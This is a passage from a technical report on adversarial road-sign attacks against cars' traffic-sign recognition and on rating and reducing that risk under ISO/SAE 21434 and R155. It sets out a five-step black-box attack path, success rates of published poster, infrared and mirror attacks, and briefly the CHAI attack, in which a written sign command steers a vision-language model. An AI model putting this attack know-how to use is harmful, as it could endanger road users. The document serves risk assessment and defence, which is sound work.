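Ma and colleagues tested only two production cars, of different brands, with two sign types, a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so the speed limit became the main target. The researchers placed the posters straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. A run counted as a success if the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, as Wang and colleagues had recommended.

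Ma and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97 per cent but not the total number of runs. With ten runs in each scenario, that rate would fit about 29 successes out of 30. This is strong evidence that these posters worked on these two cars. It is weak evidence about any others, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge by listing the two systems and two sign types among their limitations.

Part of the gap between 6.67 and 97 per cent probably comes from the kind of attack. One group tried to hide signs and the other tried to make them appear, and spatial memorization helps the second kind of attack. The patterns, cars and sign types also differed, so the two figures are not evidence that attacks improved fifteenfold within a year. The projects are also not fully independent, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both.

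Ma and colleagues ran more detailed tests on research detectors. They printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. Averaged over all conditions, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3 per cent of frames. The rate for the 5 km/h limit was above 96 per cent even at night. The rate for the stop sign fell from 85.4 per cent in sun to 47.8 per cent at night, when the poster was hard to see from a distance.

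They argue that even the night-time rate could mean 100 per cent success on a car with spatial memorization, because the poster has to work only once. The formula for appearing attacks supports this if a single registration is enough. The 100 per cent figure is still a prediction, since they drove the production cars past the posters only on a sunny afternoon.

The posters were more conspicuous than the description suggests. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of the type in question. For DiffSign's images 21 per cent said yes, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs, so most people were not fooled in the way the network was. But only 41 per cent thought the images likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 per cent for an older attack. The survey used still images, so it can't show whether a driver passing at speed would notice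 such a poster or report it.

### Transfer between research models

DiffSign matters to a black-box attacker because it works about as well, on average, on other detectors as on its surrogate, the network it was designed on. In simulated scenes, Ma and colleagues compared it with a stop-sign attack from 2019. The older attack worked in 98.6 per cent of cases on its own surrogate but in about 5 per cent, on average, on seven other detectors. DiffSign worked in 82 per cent of cases on its surrogate and in about 83 per cent, on average, on the other seven, though the rate on one of them was only 42 per cent. The researchers say they do not understand well why it transfers so readily.

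A manufacturer might argue to an assessor that attacks overfit to the surrogate, so an outsider without the car's own network has little chance of success. This argument was fair for the 2019 attack but is much weaker for DiffSign. Nobody has explained the difference, so nobody can say which features of a network would restore the manufacturer's advantage.

Other recent work also reports transfer, but only on research models. Ji and colleagues confined their pattern to a thin band around the edge of the sign, leaving the digits and symbols clear for human readers. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The signs fooled the network they were designed on in 78.3 per cent of cases and three other classifiers in 43 to 52 per cent.

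Those numbers come from a limited test. Ji and colleagues printed only the signs designed on the network whose patterns transferred best. Patterns designed on the other three networks transferred poorly to that one, so the direction of transfer matters as well as the method. The researchers photographed the signs from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres, a sheet of A4, which is 21 centimetres wide, fills the same angle as a 60-centimetre road sign at a little over 4 metres. A car has to read a sign from much further away, and the success rate was already falling as the distance grew. The researchers also cropped the photographs to the sign, so the test left out the detector.

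In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues tried to improve transfer by designing one patch to exploit weaknesses shared by two detectors. They then tested it on a third detector that they had not used in the design. On a standard accuracy measure out of 100, that detector scored about 57 with a plain grey patch in the picture and 32 with the adversarial one. The grey patch is a control that separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of an object. The attack concerns objects in general, such as people and vehicles, rather than signs specifically. Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches in real scenes but give no success rate for those tests.

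Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a near-infrared display, which a camera can pick up but a person can't see. An attacker can switch it on remotely and change what it shows. They tested it with two traffic signs on 12 classification models, at up to 20 metres and in varying light, and report high success rates. They covered more models and longer distances than Ji and colleagues but, like them, tested classification models rather than cars.

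*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys other ways to alter a sign's appearance without sticking anything obvious to it. One group used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier classified it as 80 km/h. Another used light-emitting diodes to add stripes that people do not see to the camera's image. A third designed reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and take effect only in a car's headlights at night. Some of these methods would leave nothing on the sign for an inspector to find.

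The Decoder describes a different kind of attack, called CHAI, in which a sign with a readable command such as "Turn left" steers a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together. Researchers tested it in simulation and on a robotic vehicle. A traffic-sign classifier that can only choose from a fixed list of sign types cannot obey a command, so these results have little bearing on such classifiers. They would matter if a manufacturer replaced the classifier with a vision-language model.

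None of the 2026 transfer results comes from a production car. They are evidence of how likely a pattern designed on one network is to work on another, but not of whether it will get past the rest of a car's TSR system.

### What the car tests leave open

The three projects that report success rates for production cars worked under rather different conditions.

| Project | Cars | Speed | Light | Repetitions |
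|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | 1 | 30–70 km/h | Daylight, over several hours | Several laps |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 8 km/h (5 mph) | Sun | 3 per combination |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 | Not given | Sunny afternoon | 10 per scenario |

Seven cars are a very small sample of the vehicle types on sale, and they are hard to match to any particular type. Morgulis and colleagues do not name their car, and Ma and colleagues hid the marks that would identify the brands, for responsible disclosure. An assessor therefore cannot look up whether the vehicle under examination, or one with the same camera unit, was among those that failed. It is reasonable to ask the manufacturer, which may know if the researchers contacted it.

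Wang and colleagues drove at walking pace or slightly faster on the empty top deck of a car park. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign at 8 km/h, but just over two seconds at 50 km/h. If the system processes images at a constant rate, it processes about six times as many images of the sign at the lower speed. For a car that stores a single detection, each extra image is another chance for a hiding attack to fail. The low success rate they measured may therefore somewhat overstate the cars' resistance, and the same attacks might succeed more often on an ordinary road. Higher speed has the opposite effect on appearing attacks, because the system has fewer chances to detect a poster. Speed also blurs the image, which could spoil a finely detailed pattern. A test at road speed would be needed to show which effect is larger.

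Most printed patterns probably work better in good light, as the night-time results for DiffSign's stop sign suggest. A test in sunshine is therefore close to the attacker's best case for an ordinary poster. An assessor cannot use it to judge the reflective patches, which work in headlights. None of the three tests included rain or fog.

A car may also display a false sign without acting on it. In a simulated car, DiffSign's false stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while three other attacks never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range, because the simulated car recognised their poster from further away and had time to react. The two production cars they tested displayed a false 5 km/h limit, but they did not report that either car slowed down. A car that passes the reading to its speed limiter might brake sharply on a fast road, or its software might reject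 such a low limit as implausible. The McAfee test shows that a misread sign can make a production car accelerate, but not how many current cars would do so.

A car that obeys a false reading or misses a real sign will not necessarily crash. The Drive argued in February 2026 that a self-driving car would still sense cross traffic and brake if a stop sign were hidden. This is a fair objection to the more alarming accounts of these attacks, but it is weaker for speed limits, because sensing cross traffic does not help a car detect that it is doing 80 in a 30 zone. It is also weaker for an ordinary car with driver assistance, which relies on the driver to catch errors. That driver may have stopped watching the signs because the car reads them.

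Researchers staged all of the attacks on production cars described here, with someone ready to take over. The results are evidence of what a prepared person can do to certain cars, but not of how often anyone attempts it on public roads. An assessor therefore has to judge the likelihood of an attack from the skill, equipment, and access to a suitable car that an attacker would need.

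## Rating the risk under ISO/SAE 21434

A manufacturer that treats an altered sign as a cyber threat has to assess the risk. In the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how easy it is to carry out, combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide how to treat the risk.

Three imaginary cars show how this works. They have the same camera and classifier but use the result differently.

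- Car A only displays the speed limit.
- Car B adjusts its speed to the limit while a driver supervises.
- Car C drives itself, and nobody in it has to watch the road.

### From the item to the attack path

The analysis starts with the item. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes an item as a component or set of components that implements a function at vehicle level. Here the item is the whole TSR system, from the camera to the display or speed control. The road sign is outside the item, in its operational environment.

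The engineers also write down their assumptions about that environment. If they assumed that road signs are genuine, they would exclude the attack from the analysis before anyone rated it, so an assessor would benefit from reading the assumptions early.

Next, the engineers list the assets, which are things of value with a property worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. The most useful asset to list here is the speed limit that the system reports. An attacker compromises its integrity by making the system report a false limit, and its availability by hiding a real sign. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, list the network's outputs as an asset and count errors caused by adversarial input as a loss of integrity. This approach covers attacks that do not alter any data in the car.

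A damage scenario describes the harm to a road user, such as a car that speeds through a 30 zone and hits someone. A threat scenario describes what could cause that harm, such as an attacker altering a 30 sign so that the classifier reads it as 80. The threat scenario is the same for all three cars, but the damage scenarios differ because each car uses the false limit differently.

The attack path is the series of deliberate steps that carries out the threat scenario. For a black-box transfer attack it might be:

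1. Buy or rent a car of the target model.
2. Design patterns on a surrogate network.
3. Print the patterns and try them on the car until one works.
4. Put that pattern on a 30 sign on a chosen road.
5. Wait for a car of the same model to pass, register a limit of 80 and pass it to the display or speed control.

Engineers often learn to rate risk from the headlamp system that ISO/SAE 21434 uses as its worked example. TTVMA's *Industrial guideline for road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2026), a guide from Taiwan's vehicle manufacturers' association, goes through the example in detail. The headlamp system has a camera that detects oncoming cars, but all the attack paths in the guide start at the mobile connection, Bluetooth or the diagnostic port. A team using the example as a template could easily leave out attacks through the camera lens.

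### Impact

The engineers rate each damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They derive the safety rating from the functional safety standard, ISO 26262. ISO/SAE 21434 does not set weights for the categories, and according to TTVMA many companies use the highest of the four ratings.

For the three cars, safety is the category that matters most.

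| Car | Damage scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| A | The display shows 80 in a 30 zone. The driver believes it for a while and has a collision that causes minor injuries. | Moderate |
| B | The car accelerates towards 80. The driver brakes late, and someone is badly hurt but will probably survive. | Major |
| C | The car accelerates towards 80 with nobody watching and kills a pedestrian. | Severe |

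An assessor could argue that all three cars should be rated severe, because a pedestrian hit at 80 will probably die whoever was driving. The table instead assumes that an attentive driver will usually prevent the worst outcome.

In *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) used the scheme from EVITA, an earlier research project, to rate attacks on speed limits that cars receive by radio. They expected false speed-limit notifications to cause light or moderate injuries in several vehicles, but severe injuries, including to pedestrians, if an attacker raised the limit that roadside equipment enforces.

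EVITA also rates controllability separately, meaning how easily a driver could avoid the accident. ISO/SAE 21434 calculates the risk value from impact and feasibility alone, so assessors have to account for an attentive driver in the impact rating. Car B's impact rating of major therefore depends on its driver still watching the road signs. If drivers stop watching them, car B should get the same rating as car C.

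### The points for attack feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434 lets manufacturers choose how to rate attack feasibility and gives three example methods. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, assigns points to five things an attack requires. A higher total means the attack is harder, so its feasibility is lower. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the example values.

| Factor | Levels and points |
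|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; over 6 months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

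A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. TTVMA gives the same points and bands, although its table for elapsed time stops at six months. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) also gives 17 and 19 points for the two longest periods. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list 10 points for up to six months, but that figure is from EVITA. Using it in an ISO/SAE 21434 analysis could change the rating.

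In TTVMA's descriptions of the expertise levels, a layman can follow published instructions, a proficient attacker knows the simple and popular methods, and an expert understands the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. Designing a road-sign pattern that transfers to an unknown network probably takes an expert.

The score for knowledge of the item depends on the kind of attack. Source code counts as confidential, and a supplier's trained weights presumably would too, so an attack that needs the weights scores 7 points. A black-box transfer attack needs only public information and scores 0.

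The window of opportunity is harder to rate, because TTVMA's examples all concern access to the vehicle or its parts. Pairing with a car over Bluetooth is "easy", plugging into the diagnostic port of an unlocked car is "moderate", and opening up a chip to read its contents is "difficult". Someone altering a road sign needs a few minutes at a public roadside without anyone stopping them, but no access to the victim's car. The pattern then has to stay up until a suitable car passes. "Easy" seems reasonable, and choosing "unlimited" instead would change the total by only one point.

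Standard equipment is anything the attacker can readily get, such as a laptop. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, and TTVMA's examples include a test bench for vehicle electronics. A computer and a good printer are standard. The car used for testing might raise the rating to specialised, although an attacker can rent one.

### One attack, two ratings

Take an expert who uses only public information and standard equipment and has easy access to the sign. The points before elapsed time are

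6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 7

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. If the expert can do all this within a month, the total is 7 + 4 = 11 and feasibility is high. If it takes up to six months, the total is 7 + 17 = 24 and feasibility is low. (With EVITA's 10 points it would have been 17, or medium.)

The engineers then look up the risk value in a matrix. Marques and colleagues and TTVMA both give the standard's example:

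| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the three cars, the results are as follows.

| Time the attack takes | Total points | Feasibility | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 7 | High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Up to 1 week | 8 | High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
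| Up to 1 month | 11 | High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Up to 6 months | 24 | Low | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Over 6 months | 26 | Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This attacker never gets a medium rating, however long the attack takes. The total jumps from 11 to 24 once the work takes longer than a month, so a five-week attack gets the same rating as one that takes half a year. That 13-point jump is larger than the full range of any other factor. The widest of the others, knowledge of the item, runs from 0 to 11.

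Small changes to the other factors can also change the rating. If the engineers rate the window of opportunity as moderate, the one-month attack gets 14 points, which is medium, and the six-month attack gets 27, which is very low. Counting the test car as specialised equipment would also make the one-month attack medium.

The company then uses the risk value to decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through a contract or insurance, for example) or retain it. Each company sets its own limit for retaining risks. TTVMA offers a sample policy under which a company may retain risks of 1 or 2 but must avoid, reduce or share any higher risk. Under that policy, the manufacturer of car A or car B could retain the risk from the six-month attack but not the risk from the one-month attack. The manufacturer of car C could not retain the risk from either attack.

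A manufacturer that retains a risk has to record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim" and keep monitoring the risk. If the reason is that the attack takes more than a month, the assessor should ask what evidence supports that estimate. The tests on production cars did not establish how long a competent outsider, starting from nothing, would need to find a pattern that works on a particular model. The manufacturer could find out by hiring a team to try. Otherwise, its engineers are guessing the time needed, which affects the result more than any other number.

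### The simpler methods

The other two example methods need less information. The attack-vector method considers only how close the attacker has to get. An attack over a network has high feasibility, one from an adjacent position medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. The third method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for rating software weaknesses. It multiplies four values, for the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something:

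*E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U*

Breier and Hou showed that every attack requiring physical access gets the lowest feasibility rating, "very low", however easy it is. For these attacks, *V* is 0.20 and the other three values multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* cannot exceed 0.91. Any *E* up to 1.05 is rated very low.

If the engineers classify a sticker on a road sign as a physical attack, these methods give risk values of 1 for cars A and B and 2 for car C. The manufacturer could then retain all three risks under TTVMA's sample policy. But because the attacker never touches the car, an engineer could reasonably classify the attack as "adjacent" instead. The attack-vector method would then give medium feasibility and risk values of 2, 3 and 4. The result would depend on the label, and neither label accounts for how well the classifier resists the attack.

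TTVMA suggests using the attack-vector method early in a project, when engineers have little information, and one of the more detailed methods later. An assessor who finds a very low rating based only on the word "physical" should ask for a proper analysis.

### What the points leave out

The attack-potential method does not score success rate separately. Two patterns that take equally long to make get the same points, even if one fools every passing car and the other fools one in ten.

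The chance of finding a pattern that works does affect elapsed time, and a small change in that chance can have a large effect on the risk rating. Suppose an attacker needs a day and a half to design, print and test each pattern. If 5 per cent of patterns work on the target car, the attacker will need 30 days on average to find one. If 4 per cent work, it will take about 38 days. That one-point difference changes the attack's feasibility from high to low and car C's risk value from 5 to 3. An attacker who tested patterns in batches would be much faster.

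Publishing an attack can also quickly change its rating. The first person to develop it may need expertise and months of work, but anyone who copies it needs much less. Breier and Hou give the example of using an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a check on a car's software, which they score at 27 points for the first attacker (very low feasibility) and 11 for someone repeating it (high feasibility). Smart card certifiers rate the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks for the person who repeats them, partly because a vehicle may stay in service for well over a decade.

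An attack in which a layman downloads a pattern, prints it and puts it up within a day would score just 1 point, for the window of opportunity, but only if the pattern works on the target car. Patterns from the academic literature mostly failed on the production cars in the largest test, so the manufacturer does not have to assume that every published pattern threatens its car. Once someone had published a pattern that worked on that model, a low risk rating would be harder to defend, and the manufacturer would have to rate the attack again.

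The points also do not show how many cars one pattern can affect. Every car of the same model with the same software may misread the same poster, and the attacker can print more copies. EVITA partly accounts for this by rating severity higher when several vehicles are affected. ISO/SAE 21434 has no field for it, but manufacturers may add their own impact categories. Hamon and Junklewitz say that a successful attack on a whole fleet would increase the potential impact by orders of magnitude.

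The risk rating also leaves out detectability. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows the effect by simulating attacks on a car's internal network that target a lane-keeping system. One attack fed the system false position data that closely resembled normal data. It pushed the car out of its lane, and none of the seven monitors raised an alarm for more than 2.4 per cent of the data. Another attack sent random values, and the best monitors raised an alarm almost all the time. Both attacks got a risk value of 5 because both had severe impact and high feasibility.

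The researchers propose multiplying impact and feasibility by the share of the attack that goes undetected. This gives the stealthy attack a risk value of 4.91 and the random one 1.01. The random attack's value seems too low, because that attack still threw the car far out of its lane in the simulation. Detecting an attack reduces the risk only if the car or driver can respond in time. For an altered sign, car B's driver might have a few seconds to respond to a warning, while car C would need a safe way to continue without the sign.

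None of the five factors captures how easily people would notice an attack. This also affects an argument that manufacturers might make, that someone who wants a car to speed would put up an ordinary fake 80 sign rather than compute an adversarial pattern. In Breier and Hou's formal version, one attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors, and the dominated path then adds nothing to the risk. A fake sign seems to dominate an adversarial one on this test. But other drivers would notice an 80 sign outside a school and someone would probably report it, while a poster that looks like street art might stay up for weeks.

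Easier attacks can also raise the risk rating. When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility rating among them. Anyone could repeat McAfee's electrical-tape test in a day. If a strip of tape has the same effect on the car under assessment, the rating is the same whether a more sophisticated pattern would take one month or six.

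Some researchers doubt that a single total can represent an attacker's effort. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured an attack on a road-sign classifier in which they tampered with half of its training images. Accuracy fell from 94 to 6 per cent. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes of computing, and used 9 per cent of a processor's capacity and some 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no sensible way to combine these figures and concluded that people have to interpret them separately. This attack requires access to the training data, which putting up a poster does not, but both raise the problem of adding up unlike quantities.

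Engineers also disagree about the individual factors. Breier and Hou cite industry researchers, Greiner and colleagues, who found that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results, and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. They also cite Kamtam and colleagues, who found that this factor fails to distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. An altered sign has features of both, so two careful teams could easily rate it differently.

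### How published ratings compare

Pavlitska and colleagues rated several attacks on the perception networks of highly automated vehicles. The attack most similar to an adversarial sign uses a sticker on a vehicle to make the network detect an empty road. They rated its impact high because it could cause a crash, its feasibility medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and its risk high. They did not publish points for the five factors, but the one-month attack above would also get medium feasibility if its window of opportunity were moderate. The vehicles they consider resemble car C, for which severe impact and medium feasibility give a risk value of 4.

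The rating does not apply to car A or car B. In a separate safety analysis under ISO 26262, Pavlitska and colleagues gave adversarial misclassification the worst controllability rating because a highly automated vehicle cannot rely on a driver to step in. The same sticker would pose less risk to a car whose driver was watching the road.

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) is more reassuring about stickers. It uses ISO/SAE 21434 to rate published attacks on vehicle cameras, and gives the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues low feasibility and a risk value of only 2, because the attack required expertise and full access to the network. It gives a risk value of 5 to two attacks that project images onto objects. These attacks need specialised equipment and an expert but no knowledge of the network.

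Much of the difference between the two sticker ratings comes from what each team assumed the attacker would need. Kühr and colleagues rated the attack as its inventors carried it out, on their own network. Pavlitska and colleagues rated a general scenario, and the only obstacle they mention is getting close. The general scenario is more useful for a type approval, because an attacker can use a surrogate network instead. The feasibility criteria Kühr and colleagues list also omit elapsed time, which made the most difference in the example above.

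Pavlitska and colleagues mention two other analyses. Ghosh and colleagues applied a TARA to the perception system of an automated vehicle and included attacks on traffic signs as a scenario. Grosse and colleagues looked at the exposure and severity of attacks on various driving tasks but did not complete a full TARA. Exposure differs from feasibility, since an attack can be easy to carry out against a system that attackers rarely get a chance to reach.

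Risk ratings can differ even when the method is agreed. Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp example using a public catalogue of attack patterns, which lists how likely each attack is and how much skill it takes. For a forged Bluetooth signal that turns the headlamps off, they got a risk value of 3, while the standard's example gives 4. Under TTVMA's sample policy, the manufacturer would have to act on either value, but if the values had been 2 and 3, it would have to act only on the 3.

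Hamon and Junklewitz tested whether people with expertise in AI and cyber security could repeat the GRAPHITE attack from its published description and code, but they did not assign a rating. Such a test gives better evidence about elapsed time and expertise than a discussion does. They had to fix technical problems in the published code, and the paper omitted some of the settings they needed. They then wrote their own version, which achieved an average success rate of 75 per cent on a computer, close to the original 78 per cent.

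The attack was less reliable under other conditions. With a different set of simulated distortions, its success rate fell to 55 per cent. In another series of tests, the rate was 70 per cent without added distortions, 23 per cent after a change of perspective, and as low as 7 per cent with several effects combined. In laboratory tests with patterns printed on ordinary A4 paper and placed on a real stop sign, the attack worked fairly well under changes in lighting, but a small change in the camera's angle could make it fail.

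Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that attackers could not easily do this on real roads without significant resources and knowledge, and that this should lower the assessment of the threat. A manufacturer could fairly cite the study to support a longer elapsed time. It is weaker support for a specific figure of more than a month, because they do not say how long the work would take an attacker.

Hamon and Junklewitz also set themselves a harder task than an attacker faces, because they wanted a reliable way to produce patterns for many pairs of signs. An attacker needs only one pattern that works on one model of car and can discard the failures. But the researchers had full access to the network they attacked, which an outsider would not have. Much of their difficulty came from poor documentation and the lack of ready-made software in 2023, so a rating that relies on those obstacles could become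 outdated as soon as someone releases a good tool.

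## Reducing the risk when the classifier cannot be fixed

Reducing the risk is the most practical of the four treatment options in ISO/SAE 21434 for altered signs. Avoiding the risk means leaving out the TSR system or disconnecting it from the speed control, which would turn car B into car A. Sharing the risk through a supplier contract or an insurance policy determines who pays after a crash but does not make pedestrians safer. Retaining the risk is realistic only if the risk value is already low.

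*Heuristic Risk Treatment for ISO/SAE 21434 Development Projects* (Jakobs, Werner and colleagues) describes two ways to reduce a risk: making the attack harder or making its consequences less serious. For altered signs, reducing the consequences is more durable, because gentle acceleration still limits the harm after someone publishes the pattern and the attack becomes easy.

### What paragraph 7.3.4 requires

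Paragraph 7.3.4 of R155 requires the manufacturer to use "proportionate" mitigations to protect the vehicle type against the risks identified in its risk assessment. R155 defines a mitigation as a measure that reduces risk, so a measure can qualify without stopping every attack. The definition of risk assessment includes judging whether a risk is "acceptable or tolerable", which implies that some risk may remain.

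The manufacturer must use every mitigation in Annex 5 that is relevant to the risk. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, it must use "another appropriate mitigation". For cars first approved before 1 July 2024, this duty also expressly applies if a listed mitigation is technically not feasible, and the manufacturer must give the authority its feasibility assessment. For cars first approved on or after that date, it is safer to argue that the listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient than that it is infeasible.

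The entries closest to an adversarial sign list four mitigations, none of which helps much. M20 calls for security controls on systems with remote access, and M9 for measures against unauthorised access, but an attacker can put up a poster without accessing any system. M9 is also the only mitigation for the entry that includes the magnet and the gearbox sensor, and it would not stop the magnet either. M23 calls for best practices in software and hardware development, which could include almost any measure described below but does not help the manufacturer choose one.

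M10 looks the most promising, but it can't authenticate ordinary traffic signs. It requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. The sender of a radio message signs it with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the message. An ordinary painted sign carries no signature to check. A highway authority could in principle print a signed code on its signs, stating the limit and the location, but the car would still have to obey the millions of signs without one, and an attacker would alter one of those. The manufacturer can't add the codes itself because it doesn't control the roads.

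The most useful text is a note in Table B5 of Annex 5, where UNECE writes that attacks manipulating sensor data "could be mitigated by correlating the data from different sources of information". This is the only mitigation in the annex that suits a sensor working properly on a false input, and a manufacturer could reasonably cite it in support of "another appropriate mitigation". However, the wording is "could" rather than "shall", and the note appears among threats to the vehicle's own data, such as falsified mileage and blocked tracking messages. Annex 5 lists categories of mitigation rather than methods, as Jakobs and colleagues point out, so the manufacturer has to decide which sources to correlate and what the car does when they conflict.

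### Checking the sign against the map

The car estimates its position, matches it to a stretch of road on a stored map and looks up the speed limit there. If the camera reports 80 where the mapped limit is 30, the software must resolve the conflict. To avoid this conflict, an attacker has to corrupt the map or the position signal as well as the sign, which takes different skills and equipment.

How much protection this gives depends on the rule for conflicts:

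- If the camera wins, the map adds nothing.
- If the map wins, an altered sign does no harm where the map is right, but the car ignores genuine temporary limits at roadworks and new limits that the map does not yet include.
- If the lower value wins, an altered sign cannot make the car exceed the mapped limit, but a false 5 km/h sign can still slow it down.

Even the third rule fails when someone hides a temporary sign. Suppose roadworks reduce a limit from 100 to 50 and a sticker stops the camera from reading the 50. The map still shows 100, so both sources give the wrong speed. Position errors can also make the system use the limit for the wrong road, for example where a service road runs beside a motorway. A map that the manufacturer updates from its customers' cameras is also less independent than it appears, because several cars that misread the same poster could add the false limit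 to it.

There is little evidence on whether cars check camera readings against a map. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer camera-based TSR. For 12 of them, they found no mention of any source except the camera, but these cars may still have a map check that the manuals leave out. Their road tests don't show whether cars use one either, because the temporary signs they put up in a car park would not be on any map. A manufacturer that relies on a map check should therefore test it on its own car, including at roadworks.

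### Agreement across images, and memory

A second check compares the camera's successive readings of the same sign. Tracking software gives each detected object an identifier and tries to keep it from one image to the next, as Dede and colleagues describe. The system can require several matching readings of a sign before it accepts a speed limit. This stops patterns that work only from one angle or distance, as many printed patterns do. It is weak against a poster that fools the network throughout the vehicle's approach.

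Waiting for more readings is less of a problem for speed limits than for stop signs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign, so the software had the whole approach to collect readings. A stop sign leaves less time because the car or driver has to react before reaching it.

*AD²* (2026) proposes a trained detector that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between two successive moments. It protects an end-to-end driving network, which turns images directly into driving decisions, not a sign classifier. The method should suit attacks that disturb one camera's image, but it may find no inconsistency when the attack is a printed poster, because every camera facing the poster records the same pattern.

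A car that remembers the signs it has detected is harder to attack by hiding a sign but easier to attack by making a false one appear. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the three cars with this spatial memorization saw a sign for one second and still remembered it after the researchers had hidden it for a minute. To estimate the effect on attacks, the researchers measured printed stop-sign attacks frame by frame on research networks and calculated the success rate against a car with such a memory. Across three hiding attacks and six networks that the attacks were not designed on, including memory lowered the average success rate from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent. For one research team's pair of attacks, the calculated rate was 12.4 per cent for hiding a sign and 64.2 per cent for making one appear. The rates that include memory were calculated for cars at 25 to 35 mph, not measured on production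 cars.

The same asymmetry applies to any defence added to such a car. The defence has to succeed only once during the approach to counter a hiding attack, but every time to counter an appearing attack.

When a sign is altered from 30 to 80, the system detects the sign but misreads its value, so the attack fits neither case exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The pattern has to work from far away if the system keeps the first reading, and close to the sign if it keeps the last. A manufacturer could instead have the system keep the lowest limit it reads from a given sign during the approach. An attacker who wanted the car to speed would then have to make the system read the limit too high at every reading. However, a single misreading, hostile or accidental, could slow the car unnecessarily.

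Jakobs and colleagues recommend recording such side effects by scoring each defence from −2 to +2 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Memory would score positively for availability, because real signs are harder to hide, and negatively for integrity, because false signs persist. A risk file that lists memory only as a mitigation would omit the harm to integrity.

### A second sensor or a second network

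According to Dede and colleagues, lidar works better than a camera in rain, fog and sudden changes of light. Because it measures distance, it can confirm that a flat board of the right size stands at the roadside. That would help against a sign projected onto a wall, but not against a sticker that makes a 30 sign read as 80, because the sign keeps its shape and position and range measurements do not include the printed digits.

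Attackers can also target both sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe the "frustum attack", which places false lidar points where they are consistent with the camera image. Its inventors tested it on three lidar-only systems and five that combined lidar with a camera. Another attack in the same survey uses one patch to hide a pedestrian from visible-light and infrared detectors at once. These attacks concern vehicles and pedestrians rather than signs, but they are a reason not to treat two sensors as independent checks on each other.

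A second classifier, with a different design and different training images, is cheaper because it can use the same camera. It helps less when an attack on the first classifier also fools the second. In simulated tests by Ma and colleagues, a second network would have contradicted the first almost every time under the 2019 stop-sign attack, but would usually have made the same mistake under DiffSign. One detector resisted DiffSign much better than the others, which suggests that manufacturers should test candidates for the second network against attacks rather than rely on a different design alone.

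A system with two networks also needs a rule for when they disagree. If either network alone can report a sign, an attacker will find it harder to hide a real sign but easier to make a false one appear. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. The rule also affects ordinary driving, because if each network misreads 1 per cent of genuine signs and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 2 per cent of those signs.

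### Limiting what a sign can do

All the measures so far are meant to detect the misreading. The manufacturer can also limit what the car does with a reading, whether or not anyone has detected an attack.

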